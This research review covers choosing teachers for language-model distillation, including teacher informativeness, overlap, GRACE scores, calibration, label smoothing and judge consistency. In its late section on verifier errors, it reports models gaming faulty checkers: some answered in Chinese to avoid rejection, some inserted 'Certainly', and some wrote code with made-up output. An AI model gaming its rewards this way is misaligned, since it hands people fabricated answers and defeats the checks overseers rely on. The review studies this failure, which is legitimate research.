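*Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four teachers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base: the post-trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, and the same two models after reinforcement learning on mathematics. The 4B model with reinforcement learning was the best at mathematics, averaging 65.4% over seven tests, but in the training curves it produced the worst student, whose accuracy on AIME 2025, a hard American school competition, stayed near 2%. The best student came from the 1.7B model with reinforcement learning, which was second at mathematics with 50.2%.

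To explain this, Wang and colleagues measured whether a teacher favours the student's correct answers over its incorrect ones. For each answer, they computed *r̄*, the average over its tokens of the usual on-policy distillation reward, ln *q* − ln *p*, where *q* is the teacher's probability for that token and *p* is the student's.

The *informativeness* of the teacher is the mean of this quantity over correct answers minus its mean over incorrect ones:

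$$\mathcal I=\operatorname{mean}(\bar r\mid\text{correct})-\operatorname{mean}(\bar r\mid\text{incorrect})$$

Both means are usually negative, because a student's text tends to be more likely under the student than under any other model. If the means are −0.10 for correct answers and −0.25 for incorrect ones, the informativeness is +0.15, and training pushes the student towards its correct answers. If the values are swapped, training pushes the student towards its mistakes.

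The teacher that performed best itself had an informativeness below zero throughout training. Informativeness was near zero for the two ordinary teachers, whose students improved quickly and then levelled off. For the teacher whose student improved most, it started below zero and rose above it later in training. The results therefore suggest that the measure is better for monitoring a teacher during training than for choosing one beforehand, since an early reading would have ranked the most successful teacher below both ordinary ones.

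The size of the effect is also uncertain. In the same paper's results table, the best-performing teacher's student scored 13.5% on AIME 2025, but the curves show about 2%, apparently for the same models and training method. The rival teacher's student scored 13.7%. Averaged over all seven tests, the two students differ by 0.5 to 3.6 points, depending on the version of distillation.

A teacher can also be informative and still fail. Li and colleagues randomly paired correct answers with incorrect ones and checked how often each of their two teachers for R1-Distill-1.5B gave the correct answer a higher average score. The teacher that worked did so 73% of the time, and the one that failed did so 75% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that the failing teacher's signals at different tokens cancel out when training combines them, but they have not tested this.

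*When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) found strong interference between tokens. The student's probability for a token almost always moved in the direction of the teacher's signal when an update covered only that token, but did so only about half the time when an update covered many. This interference occurred with several teacher-student pairs, so it doesn't explain why one teacher fails and another succeeds.

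### One label, two kinds of teacher

The two studies seem to contradict each other. Both used Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student and tested a 4B Qwen3 teacher trained with reinforcement learning. That teacher did better than the ordinary post-trained 4B model in one study and worse in the other.

Li and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen3-4B-Base, so neither their teacher nor the student had gone through Alibaba's post-training. Wang and colleagues applied it to the post-trained Qwen3-4B, which already differed from the student, and this moved it further away. The results are consistent if what matters is how far the teacher's way of responding has moved from the student's.

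Wang and colleagues also tried a post-trained 1.7B student, which should be more similar to their teachers. The 4B teacher with reinforcement learning now did slightly better than the 1.7B one. Its student scored 37.5% on AIME 2025, compared with 32.5% for the other teacher's student, but the two were nearly level on two other competitions, and the 4B teacher's student did worse on a fourth. The average difference was only one point, though the paper calls the win "decisive". The post-trained student was also more capable than the earlier one, so the change doesn't isolate the effect of similarity.

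Base students may fail with post-trained teachers for a more mundane reason, which is that the two models can end their answers with different special tokens. Zhang, Liao and colleagues noticed this mismatch between Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the post-trained Qwen3-8B. The teacher gives the student's ending a very low score, so the student stops using it. The student almost never writes the teacher's ending, so that ending is never rewarded. Its answers then grow longer and become repetitive. The overlap ratio still stays high because the teacher, given repetitive text, also predicts more repetition. Making the two endings match, or leaving them out of training, prevented the collapse.

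The base-student experiments in the other two papers used post-trained teachers from the same Qwen3 series, so mismatched endings may partly explain what looked like incompatible reasoning. Researchers should check overlap measured during training against the answers.

### A teacher made from the student

The clearest comparison of a teacher's closeness to the student with its competence comes from Ma, who trained a 9B Qwen model to solve programming problems. The student scored 7.1 out of 100 before distillation. One teacher was the student's "future self", a copy that had already improved through reinforcement learning, and the other two were much stronger Qwen models.

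| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Shared probability with student at start | Student's score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future self | 14.7 | 95.2% | 13.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 30.4 | 88.5% | 3.7 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 35.0 | 87.7% | 3.2 |

Both stronger teachers roughly halved the student's score and cut its reasoning from a median of about 57,000 tokens per problem to fewer than 4,000. Small differences in shared probability add up over such long answers. All three teachers assigned the student's reasoning a lower probability than the student itself did, and the average gap per token was about six times larger for the two stronger teachers than for the future self.

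Ma identified this pattern after seeing the programming results, then correctly predicted the outcome of a mathematics experiment before running it. A 1.5B student's score rose from 47.4% to 55.2% with a later version of itself as the teacher, but only to 48.2% with a stronger 32B model. As in the study by Li and colleagues, though, the better mathematics teacher had already been trained on the problems used for distillation.

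A teacher's closeness to the student helped little without the improvement from reinforcement learning. In a control run, the programming student learned from a frozen copy of itself whose probabilities Ma had sharpened slightly. The student gained 1.8 points, about a quarter of what it gained from its future self in the matching run.

Training the future self took about 747 million tokens, compared with 35 million for the distillation that followed. It was also the same size as the student and slightly better, so a developer who had one could use it instead. The method makes more sense when the teacher needs more computation to run than the student. Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *A Stronger Teacher Within*, worked with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their internal components for each token. They made a copy that used more components for each token, repaired it by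 distilling from the original, improved it with reinforcement learning and then used it to teach the original. The original scored up to 6.5 points higher this way than when it was trained directly with reinforcement learning, and it needed no more computation to run.

A teacher that is close to one model may not be close to models fine-tuned from it. When Ma fine-tuned the student on Qwen3.8-Flash's solutions, the future-self teacher became 4.6 times further from the student, and hardly closer than the two strong models. The closest teacher is also not always the best. Ma cites work by Acikgoz and colleagues in which a 32B teacher had the smallest initial KL divergence from each of two students, but another teacher made both more accurate.

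### When teacher and student are far apart

A developer who has no close teacher can instead change the text that the teacher scores. In ordinary on-policy distillation, the student keeps writing new text as it learns. *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compares this with having the student write its answers once, before training, and reusing them throughout. Across 17 teacher-student pairs, with teachers of up to 235B parameters, the fixed text gave better results in 14. The table shows five of the pairs.

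| Student | Teacher | Initial overlap | Advantage of fixed text at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 | 62.5% | +9.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking | 63.4% | +13.1 points |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | 70.0% | +1.1 points |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −2.6 points |
| Nemotron-Cascade-2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | −0.1 points |

The fixed text helped more when the initial overlap was lower. The correlation across the 17 pairs was −0.73, so overlap accounts for about half of the variation in the fixed text's advantage. These overlap ratios come from lists of 64 tokens and are not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used 16. For example, the R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL pair, which started at about 72% in their study, has an overlap of 79.7% here.

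Zhao and colleagues think fresh text goes wrong because it grows longer during training and drifts away from anything the teacher would write, which makes the teacher's scores less useful. Li and colleagues found evidence that supports this. A teacher that took over after 1,000 tokens of the student's writing was 37 percentage points more likely than the student to reach the right answer, but after 16,000 tokens its advantage was only 2 points. Text from the original student is shorter and avoids much of the drift. It also worked better than the teacher's text on both pairs where Zhao and colleagues compared them, so it matters that the student wrote it.

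Low overlap did not prevent learning. In a comparison that used longer training answers, Qwen3-1.7B initially scored 9.0% on four mathematics competitions, while its teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, scored 47.5%. Ordinary on-policy distillation raised the student's score to 26.2%, closing 45% of the gap, while using fixed text raised it to 39.8%, closing 80%. *Mismatch Matters* (2026) also found that distillation methods gave similar results for a well-matched pair but very different results for a poorly matched one. When overlap is low, changing the method may therefore be as useful as changing the teacher. However, fixed text requires a student that can already write reasonable answers, and it did worse than fresh text with a base model.

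Another remedy is to bring the student closer first by fine-tuning it on the teacher's answers. Li and colleagues did this with 200,000 answers from Qwen3-4B. Their base student began distillation with a much higher overlap and finished with better scores than one that skipped this step. But learning to predict a teacher's answers doesn't guarantee that the student's own writing will be closer to what the teacher would write. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned two post-trained students, overlap rose by less than one percentage point and final accuracy with fixed text fell. Ma fine-tuned a base model on solutions mostly from the two strong Qwen models, and the model's own reasoning became less likely under Qwen3.8-Flash.

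### Choosing a teacher before training

Overlap requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies often hide. Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, developed a score that needs only a sample of the teacher's answers. It is meant for off-policy distillation on the teacher's own text. The score, GRACE, comes from the student's *gradients*, which describe how each parameter would have to change to make a given answer more likely. It takes four steps to compute:

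1. The teacher writes four answers to each of 512 questions, about a sixtieth of the full training set.
2. For each answer, the student's gradient is computed without training on it. A random projection compresses the gradient to 512 numbers, and a further adjustment stops short answers from looking artificially good or bad.
3. The questions are split into ten parts. For each part, the gradients from the other nine show which directions of change are common and which are rare.
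4. The gradients in the remaining part are measured by their squared size, with more weight on rare directions. The average over the ten parts is the teacher's score, and lower is better.

In symbols, where Σ<sub>*i*</sub> describes the gradients in part *i* and Σ̂<sub>−*i*</sub> describes the directions of the gradients in the other nine parts:

$$\text{GRACE}=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\right)$$

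For example, suppose there are only two directions, and the other nine parts give them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A gradient of (2, 1) contributes 2²/0.8 + 1²/0.2 = 10. A gradient of (1, 2) is just as long, but contributes 1²/0.8 + 2²/0.2 = 21.25, because most of it lies in the rare direction.

The score is roughly the sum of two terms. The bias term depends on the average gradient and becomes large for a very poor teacher, such as one that writes random text. The variance term depends on how much individual gradients differ from that average, and it accounts for most of the score among reasonable teachers. It penalises answers that would change the student in conflicting ways, especially in directions that few other answers support. A teacher whose answers cover many directions has fewer of these poorly supported directions, so variety can also improve its score.

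Panigrahi and colleagues tested GRACE with 15 teachers from five model families, each at several levels of randomness in its answers. For a 1B Llama student learning school mathematics, the rank correlation between GRACE and the student's final accuracy was 86%, where 100% would mean a perfect ranking of the teachers. For a 1B student from another family, OLMo, it was 74%. The teacher's own accuracy had a correlation of only 11% with the Llama student's. Choosing the teacher by GRACE produced a student within 0.3 points of the best available, while choosing the best-performing teacher, a 70B Llama model, produced a student 7.7 points below the best. The gain from choosing by GRACE instead of by teacher performance was therefore 7.4 points here, but only about 2 points for a 3B student on harder problems.

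These results also count against choosing the most familiar teacher. How well the Llama student could predict a teacher's answers before training correlated only 44% with the student's final accuracy, and its best teacher was a Qwen model, not another Llama. An unfamiliar teacher may be less of a problem in off-policy distillation than in on-policy distillation, because the teacher doesn't have to judge text unlike its own. GRACE can also give a deceptively good score to a teacher that repeats itself many times before answering, since repeated text is easy to predict and produces small gradients.

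Other scores for on-policy distillation also take the student into account. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) scores teachers by comparing where the teacher and student are uncertain about the next token. This score picked the best of five teachers for both students tested. *Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested how often different scores picked the better of two teachers. The teacher's own accuracy succeeded 49.2% of the time, no better than chance, while a student-aware score succeeded 83.6% of the time. But accuracy's success varied widely between pairs of teachers. It picked the better teacher in 90.9% of comparisons for one pair of mathematics teachers and 3.8% for another.

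Similarity to the student can also help developers choose among a single teacher's answers. In *On-Policy Distillation with Best-of-N Teacher Rollout Selection*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) had the teacher write up to four solutions to each problem, kept the correct ones and trained the student on the one that overlapped most with the student's own likely tokens. This raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 29.2%, or three more correct answers out of 120. The method needs an answer key to discard wrong solutions. GRACE works without one, so developers could also apply it to honesty or refusals, though its published tests cover only mathematics and a small set of science questions.

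## Does a well-calibrated teacher teach better?

A developer can measure a teacher's calibration without a student, so calibration would be a convenient way to choose a teacher. The argument that calibration matters comes from statistics. Nearly all the tests of this argument use image classifiers and measure the student's accuracy, though one experiment with weak teachers used judgements of harmlessness.

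### Why probabilities can beat labels

Suppose 70% of the blurry photographs of a certain kind show cats and 30% show dogs. A label gives the student only "cat" or "dog" for each photograph, while an ideal teacher would report 0.7 and 0.3. Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, call this ideal a *Bayes teacher*. They prove that a student's training loss has the same expected value whether it is computed from labels or from a Bayes teacher's probabilities, but that using the probabilities never increases the loss's variance and usually reduces it.

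Real teachers only approximate the true probabilities. Let *R* be the student's true average loss and *R̃* the loss measured on *N* training examples with the teacher's probabilities *q* as targets. If *q*\* stands for the true probabilities and *c* for a constant, then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\tilde R-R)^2\right]\;\le\;\frac{\operatorname{Var}(\text{loss on one example})}{N}+\left(c\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert q-q^*\rVert\right)^2$$

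The first term shrinks as the student trains on more examples, but the second does not. The table shows both effects for a student that gives each blurry photograph a 0.7 chance of showing a cat. Its loss is 0.357 (−ln 0.7) when the target is "cat" and 1.204 (−ln 0.3) when it is "dog".

| Training target | Average measured loss | Bias | Variance per photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 0.611 | 0 | 0.151 |
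| Calibrated teacher (0.7, 0.3) | 0.611 | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfident teacher (0.95, 0.05) | 0.399 | −0.212 | 0 |

With one photograph, the overconfident teacher still gives a better estimate than a label, with a squared error of 0.045 against 0.151. Averaging over more photographs reduces the labels' error but not the teacher's bias, so labels are better from the fourth photograph on. A student that copied the overconfident teacher exactly would have a true loss of 0.935, compared with 0.611 for one that copied the calibrated teacher.

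A well-calibrated teacher can still give inaccurate probabilities for individual photographs. If it reported 0.7 for every photograph, it could be perfectly calibrated, but the student wouldn't learn from it which photographs were clear.

Menon and colleagues separated the quality of a teacher's probabilities from its accuracy by making artificial teachers that all chose the same answers but exaggerated or muted the true probabilities. The students were most accurate when the probabilities were undistorted. They also trained an 8-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, using teachers of 8 to 56 layers. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities got worse, and the 14-layer teacher produced the best student. That teacher was also close to the student in size, so this result alone can't rule out the capacity gap as the explanation.

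*Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) objects that a less variable loss doesn't by itself explain why the student becomes more accurate. Morad, Shlezinger and Eldar (2026), in *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers*, partly explain this by analysing how training proceeds. When a student trains on labels, each batch of examples keeps moving its parameters even after they reach their best values. This movement stops if the student trains on the true probabilities instead and can represent them. If the probabilities come from an imperfect teacher, the movement increases with the noise in them, until labels become the better choice.

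Morad and colleagues also converted trained image classifiers into Bayesian networks, which average their predictions over many plausible parameter settings and are usually better calibrated. The conversion made the teachers about half a percentage point less accurate. But their students improved in 11 of 12 pairings, by up to about three points, though two of the gains were below 0.1. This is good evidence that a model can teach better even after becoming slightly less accurate.

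### Seventeen teachers and two measures

The weighted average gap that Rabanser and colleagues used to measure calibration is known as the *expected calibration error* (ECE). For *N* answers in confidence groups *B<sub>m</sub>*, it is

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(B_m)-\operatorname{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 24 are right. The first group has a gap of 15 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09.

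ECE usually looks only at the answer the model ranks first, but a student also learns from the probabilities of the other answers. The *adaptive calibration error* (ACE) covers all *K* classes and puts equal numbers of examples in each of *R* groups:

$$\text{ACE}=\frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\bigl|\operatorname{acc}(r,k)-\operatorname{conf}(r,k)\bigr|$$

*The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) compares 17 pretrained teachers on CIFAR-100, each distilled into two small students. The teacher's adaptive calibration error (ACE) accounted for 92% of the variation in one student's accuracy and 90% in the other's, while the teacher's accuracy accounted for 68% and 56%.

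The teachers also differed in design and size, so the correlation doesn't prove that calibration caused the difference. Kim and colleagues therefore changed the teachers' confidence without changing their answers. They softened each teacher's probabilities by dividing its raw scores by a *temperature* of 1.5. Students improved in 10 of 11 pairings on CIFAR-100, by 0.1 to 2.2 points. On ImageNet, a small student scored 68.9% without a teacher, 68.6% with the original teacher and 71.6% with the softened one.

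But softening a teacher doesn't always improve its calibration. In one pairing, softening cut the teacher's ECE from 9.3% to 2.9% but raised its ACE from 0.081 to 0.131, because the teacher had become underconfident. The student still improved by a point. Kim and colleagues suggest that a slightly underconfident teacher balances the labels used alongside it, which always assign 100% probability to one answer. When Menon and colleagues varied the temperature, the teacher's probabilities were most accurate at 2, but the student did best at 3. Reducing overconfidence may therefore matter more than minimising calibration error.

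### Does recalibration close the capacity gap?

If large teachers teach badly because they are overconfident, recalibrating them should make them teach better. Yang and Song (2021), in *Rethinking the Knowledge Distillation From the Perspective of Model Calibration*, report that it does. They fitted a temperature to each teacher and compared their students' accuracy on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the student's accuracy before and after recalibration of the teacher.

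| Student | ResNet50 teacher | ResNet101 teacher | ResNet152 teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 95.61% → 95.64% | 95.39% → 95.54% | 95.41% → 95.51% |
| ResNet34 | 95.89% → 95.59% | 95.57% → 95.69% | 95.69% → 95.77% |
| ResNet50 | | 95.61% → 95.91% | 95.51% → 95.93% |

After recalibration, larger teachers produced better ResNet34 and ResNet50 students, but the ResNet18 student still did best with the smallest teacher. The ResNet34 student scored highest with the smallest teacher before recalibration, so larger teachers came out ahead partly because recalibration made the smallest one less effective. All these differences are a few tenths of a point. Cho and Hariharan also softened their teachers' probabilities, but the larger teachers still produced worse students. Recalibration often helps a given teacher, but the evidence that it removes the capacity gap is weak.

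### The label-smoothing puzzle

*Label smoothing* trains a classifier on labels that give some probability to the wrong classes. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019) reports that smoothing reduced a CIFAR-100 classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.150 to 0.024. If low ECE made a good teacher, classifiers trained this way should have taught very well.

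Teachers trained with label smoothing did not produce better students in experiments by Müller and colleagues. They first repeated the handwritten-digit experiment of Hinton and colleagues, in which a teacher with a 0.67% error rate produced a student with 0.74%. A smoothed teacher was more accurate, at 0.59%, but its student's error rose to 0.91%. Smoothing replaced another technique for preventing overfitting, so this comparison changed two things at once. But on CIFAR-10, too, students of smoothed teachers did no better than students trained directly on smoothed labels, and sometimes did worse.

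The probabilities of the wrong answers explain this. For Hinton and colleagues' photograph of a BMW, one teacher might give 0.90 to "BMW", 0.09 to "garbage truck" and 0.01 to "carrot", and another might give 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. ECE doesn't distinguish between them because their confidence in "BMW" is the same, but only the first teacher shows that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. Smoothing pushes a classifier towards the second pattern because it sets the same target for every wrong class. This fits Menon and colleagues' theory, which requires accurate probabilities for all the answers.

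*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) disputed the finding, arguing that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart in the teacher's internal representations, which makes them easier for the student to distinguish. Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Label Smoothing and Knowledge Distillation Compatibility*, traced the disagreement to temperature. When they distilled from a smoothed teacher at a temperature of 1, the student kept the extra separation between similar classes, such as miniature and standard poodles. At higher temperatures, these classes moved closer together again. They recommend using smoothed teachers only at a temperature of 1. However, temperature can't explain all of the earlier results, because Müller and colleagues had also used a temperature of 1 for smoothed teachers in their CIFAR-10 test.

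### What language-model students inherit

An overconfident teacher can make its student both overconfident and less accurate. *Knowledge Distillation ≈ Label Smoothing* (2023) found that students inherited their teachers' confidence on four text-classification tasks. In *Task-Specific Knowledge Distillation via Intermediate Probes* (2026), a language model answered multiple-choice questions with 74.5% average confidence but only 44.7% accuracy. A student distilled from its probabilities was 48% confident and 26.6% accurate. The researchers also trained a small classifier on the language model's internal activations and used it as the teacher instead. The new student was 35.5% confident and 29.4% accurate. However, the classifier was also more accurate than the language model's own answers, so better calibration may not explain the whole gain.

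A student doesn't always inherit its teacher's calibration. Mishra, Krishna and Mishra (2023) trained image classifiers on a teacher's probabilities together with altered images, such as blends of two photographs, in *Distilling Calibrated Student from an Uncalibrated Teacher*. Some students were better calibrated than their teachers. Huang (2026) points out in *Foundations of Reliable Inference* that a student can also fail to inherit a teacher's good calibration.

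One reason is that the right level of confidence depends on what each model knows. Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, studied on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student with access to extra material, such as an expert's solution. That material gives the teacher good reason to be confident, but the student won't have it when answering users' questions. Distillation raised an 8B Qwen student's accuracy on science questions from 31.0% to 49.1%, and its average stated confidence from 89.7% to 97.2%. The student was even more overconfident before distillation, but afterwards it was almost certain of its answers even though about half of them were wrong.

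The remedy kept the teacher's guidance on the reasoning but replaced its confidence with the student's own success rate over several attempts. The student's average confidence fell to 38.2%, which was 11.8 points too low instead of 48.1 points too high. Even a well-calibrated teacher's confidence is therefore the wrong target for a student that succeeds less often than the teacher.

### Weak teachers and uncertain labels

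A teacher's calibration might matter more when the teacher is weaker than the student, because nobody may be able to check its labels. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a limit on how far the two models' calibration can differ. If *d* is the average KL divergence from the teacher's probabilities to the student's, then for a choice between two answers the result amounts to

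$$\bigl|\text{ECE}_{\text{student}}-\text{ECE}_{\text{teacher}}\bigr|\;\le\;\sqrt{1-e^{-d}}$$

If the teacher's ECE is 0.15 and the student imitates it closely, with *d* = 0.01, the student's ECE must be between 0.05 and 0.25. With *d* = 0.1, it could be anything from 0 to 0.46. The teacher's calibration therefore constrains the student's only when the student copies the teacher closely, and such a student has little room to become better calibrated than its teacher.

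Yao and colleagues tested this on harmlessness, using small models from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. Each model saw a prompt with two replies and had to predict which was labelled as preferred. Larger weak teachers produced more accurate students, but the students' ECE first fell and then rose as the teachers grew, so the most accurate student was not the best calibrated. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing aligned behaviour, but it only measured whether a model recognises a harmless reply, not whether it writes one.

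The training loss also affects what an uncertain teacher does to its student. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) analysed Bregman divergences, a family of mismatch measures that includes squared error and KL divergence. They compared ordinary cross-entropy, −Σ *q* ln *p*, with reverse cross-entropy, −Σ *p* ln *q*, where *q* is the teacher's probability and *p* is the student's. Suppose the teacher gives each of two answers a probability of 0.5, and the student gives the right one 0.9. Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.204 for this student but would be 0.693 if the student also gave each answer 0.5, so training pulls the student towards 0.5. Reverse cross-entropy is 0.693 in both cases, so an undecided teacher has no effect.

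Reverse cross-entropy also has a drawback. If the teacher's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, reverse cross-entropy used alone is lowest when the student gives the first answer a probability of 1. This discards the teacher's uncertainty, which may help accuracy but would damage calibration. Xu and colleagues got better students by combining the two losses. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that a teacher's value to linear students depends on which of its errors the student absorbs, so calibration alone can't determine a teacher's value for every student.

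### Calibration without an agreed answer

Unlike an image classifier, which chooses from a fixed list and is tested on labelled images, a language model builds its answer token by token, and calibrated probabilities for each token don't guarantee calibrated confidence in the whole answer. The student also encounters situations that the teacher would have avoided. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) found no study that tested whether a distilled agent's confidence in completing a task matches how often it succeeds.

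The existing definition of calibration fits some aligned behaviour. If honesty includes admitting doubt, for example, a developer can compare a model's stated confidence with how often it is right. It is harder to define a true probability that a reply about a dangerous subject is acceptable. One option is the share of reviewers who would accept the reply. If 70% would, a calibrated teacher reports 0.7. But in another country only 40% of reviewers might accept it, and the same teacher would be badly calibrated against their judgement. Someone therefore has to decide which reviewers count before anyone can measure the teacher's calibration error.

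A verdict of 0.7 can also mean either that the reviewers are split or that they all agree but the teacher doesn't know what they think. Menon and colleagues argue that a teacher's probabilities should mainly reflect the first kind of uncertainty, since the second is the teacher's own ignorance. *Distilling What Matters* (2026) reduces the harm from this ignorance by suppressing updates when the teacher is less certain than the student. This improved results across eight teacher-student pairs on tests that included chat alignment, mathematics and code.

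Even if a teacher's confidence is perfectly calibrated, it doesn't determine what the student should do. If the teacher is 70% sure that a request is harmless, a student that complied at random 70% of the time would match that confidence but behave badly. The designers may want the student to ask a question, give a partial answer or refuse, depending on how much harm a mistake would cause.

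## Does a consistent teacher teach better?

Consistency can mean repeatability from run to run, robustness to rewording, or applying one standard across cases. A teacher that is 70% sure of a verdict may give that verdict on one run and the opposite on the next. If a teacher applies one standard, it should prefer answer A to C whenever it prefers A to B and B to C. It also shouldn't score A above B and then choose B in a direct comparison. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts these two kinds of conflict separately.

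A teacher can pass all these tests and still be wrong. For example, if it labels every medical question as harmful, its verdicts never vary or contradict one another. For this reason, *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which had two small models score each answer three times, reports agreement between runs separately from agreement with people.

### Random and systematic errors

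Suppose two teachers each label the same 1,000 requests as harmful or harmless. The requests fall into five categories of 200, and every request in a category has the same correct label. Both teachers get 20% of the labels wrong, but one makes its mistakes at random and the other makes all of its mistakes on medical questions.

| | Random errors | Errors on medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels in total | about 200 | 200 |
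| Wrong labels on medical questions | about 40 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Wrong labels in each other category | about 40 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| Accuracy of a student that learns each category's most common label | 100% | 80% |
| Teacher's repeatability | 0.36 | 1 |

The last row uses Rabanser and colleagues' measure, (2*p* − 1)², and assumes that the random errors fall on different requests in each run. The perfectly repeatable teacher produces the worse student, and more labels from it wouldn't help. Random errors still do harm, because a student that matches the frequency of the labels will be only 80% confident in verdicts that are always right.

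Random errors average out if the correct label remains the most common one for each kind of case and the student sees enough similar cases. With five medical questions instead of 200, the wrong label would be in the majority about 6% of the time. The student must also learn the general pattern, since one that memorises individual labels will copy the mistakes. Finally, the errors must be independent. Adding more teachers may not achieve this, because different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading judges provide only about as much information as two independent ones.

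The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. If a teacher accepts a share ρ<sup>+</sup> of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ<sup>−</sup> of right ones, the average reward is 1 − ρ<sup>−</sup> for a right answer and ρ<sup>+</sup> for a wrong one. The student learns from the difference:

$$(1-\rho^-)-\rho^+ = 1-\rho^+-\rho^-$$

With 20% errors of each kind, the difference is 0.6 instead of 1, so learning should be slower but still go in the right direction. If the difference is zero, the student has nothing to learn from, and if it is negative, training favours wrong answers.

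In practice, tolerance of random errors varies widely. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7B Qwen model scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% after training with correct rewards. A Llama model of similar size collapsed with only 30% reversed, although at that rate the formula gives 0.4 and predicts only slower learning.

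### Errors a student can exploit

In the labelling example, the teacher makes mistakes only on medical questions, and the student doesn't control which questions it gets. A mistake that depends on the student's answer can do more damage, because the student can learn to give answers that trigger it.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) tested this by training two models to add and subtract decimals. They added errors to the program that checked the answers. With a correct checker, the models' success rate rose from about 20% to 90%. Random errors and systematic rejection of right answers both mostly delayed learning. When the checker rejected every right answer written in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese.

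Systematically accepting wrong answers was much worse. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy reached 85.6% with a correct checker, but stalled at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing "Certainly" and fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". Students rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of ordinary working, while those rewarded for "python" wrote code and made up its output.

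Egashira and colleagues attribute the difference to whether answers with the trigger were better or worse than average before training. Rewarding a common trigger led to collapse if its answers were worse than average, but only stalled progress if they were better. The checker's error rate was a poor predictor of harm. A checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer did less harm than one that accepted them on only one side, even though it made more errors at the start.

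A less consistent mistake can do less harm. Gupta and Joshi report that students did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that developers generally can't tell from the rewards alone which accepted answers are wrong. They therefore have to check some answers independently.

### "Patient and consistent"

In image classification, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) concluded in *Knowledge distillation* that a good teacher is "patient and consistent". By "consistent" they meant that the teacher and student should get the same view of each image. Image classifiers usually train on random crops of photographs. If the teacher gets a crop of the whole flower and the student gets only the stem, the student learns to match a prediction that doesn't fit its own crop.

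Their teacher was a large network that needed about ten times as much computation as the student, a ResNet-50. They compared four arrangements:

- The teacher's prediction for each image was computed once and reused.
- Teacher and student saw different random crops.
- Both saw the same crop.
- Both saw the same crop, blended with another image.

Each arrangement was tuned separately. Over 10,000 passes through a set of 1,020 flower photographs, the two arrangements with matching views produced more accurate students than the other two, and blending worked best. Reusing the teacher's predictions gave a lower training loss but a worse student, a sign of overfitting.

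"Patient" meant training for a very long time. On four small and medium-sized datasets, the student eventually matched its teacher and did not overfit even after a million passes through the data. On ImageNet, a long training run with blended images brought the student to 82.3% accuracy, close to the teacher's 83.0%.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether a language model needs to be consistent to teach well. The teacher was the same network throughout, and only the images it was given changed. Busbridge and colleagues point out that in ordinary language-model distillation, teacher and student already receive the same text. Training for longer also gives distilled students no lasting advantage there, since students trained without a teacher eventually catch up.

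*Toward Student-Oriented Teacher Network Training For Knowledge Distillation* (2022) addresses the question more directly because it changed the teacher. Training image classifiers to give consistent predictions made them better teachers, but the method also limited how sharply their predictions could change, so consistency may not explain all of the improvement.

### How often model judges contradict themselves

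Model judges are often inconsistent, though the rate depends on the judge and the task. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that judges agreed with their own earlier verdicts 86% of the time. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), Qwen 3 gave the same verdict on all three runs in only 61.3% of cases on MT-Bench, a conversation test, but agreement across three runs is a stricter requirement. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports that a judge's average safety scores barely changed over three runs, but an average can stay stable even when individual verdicts change.

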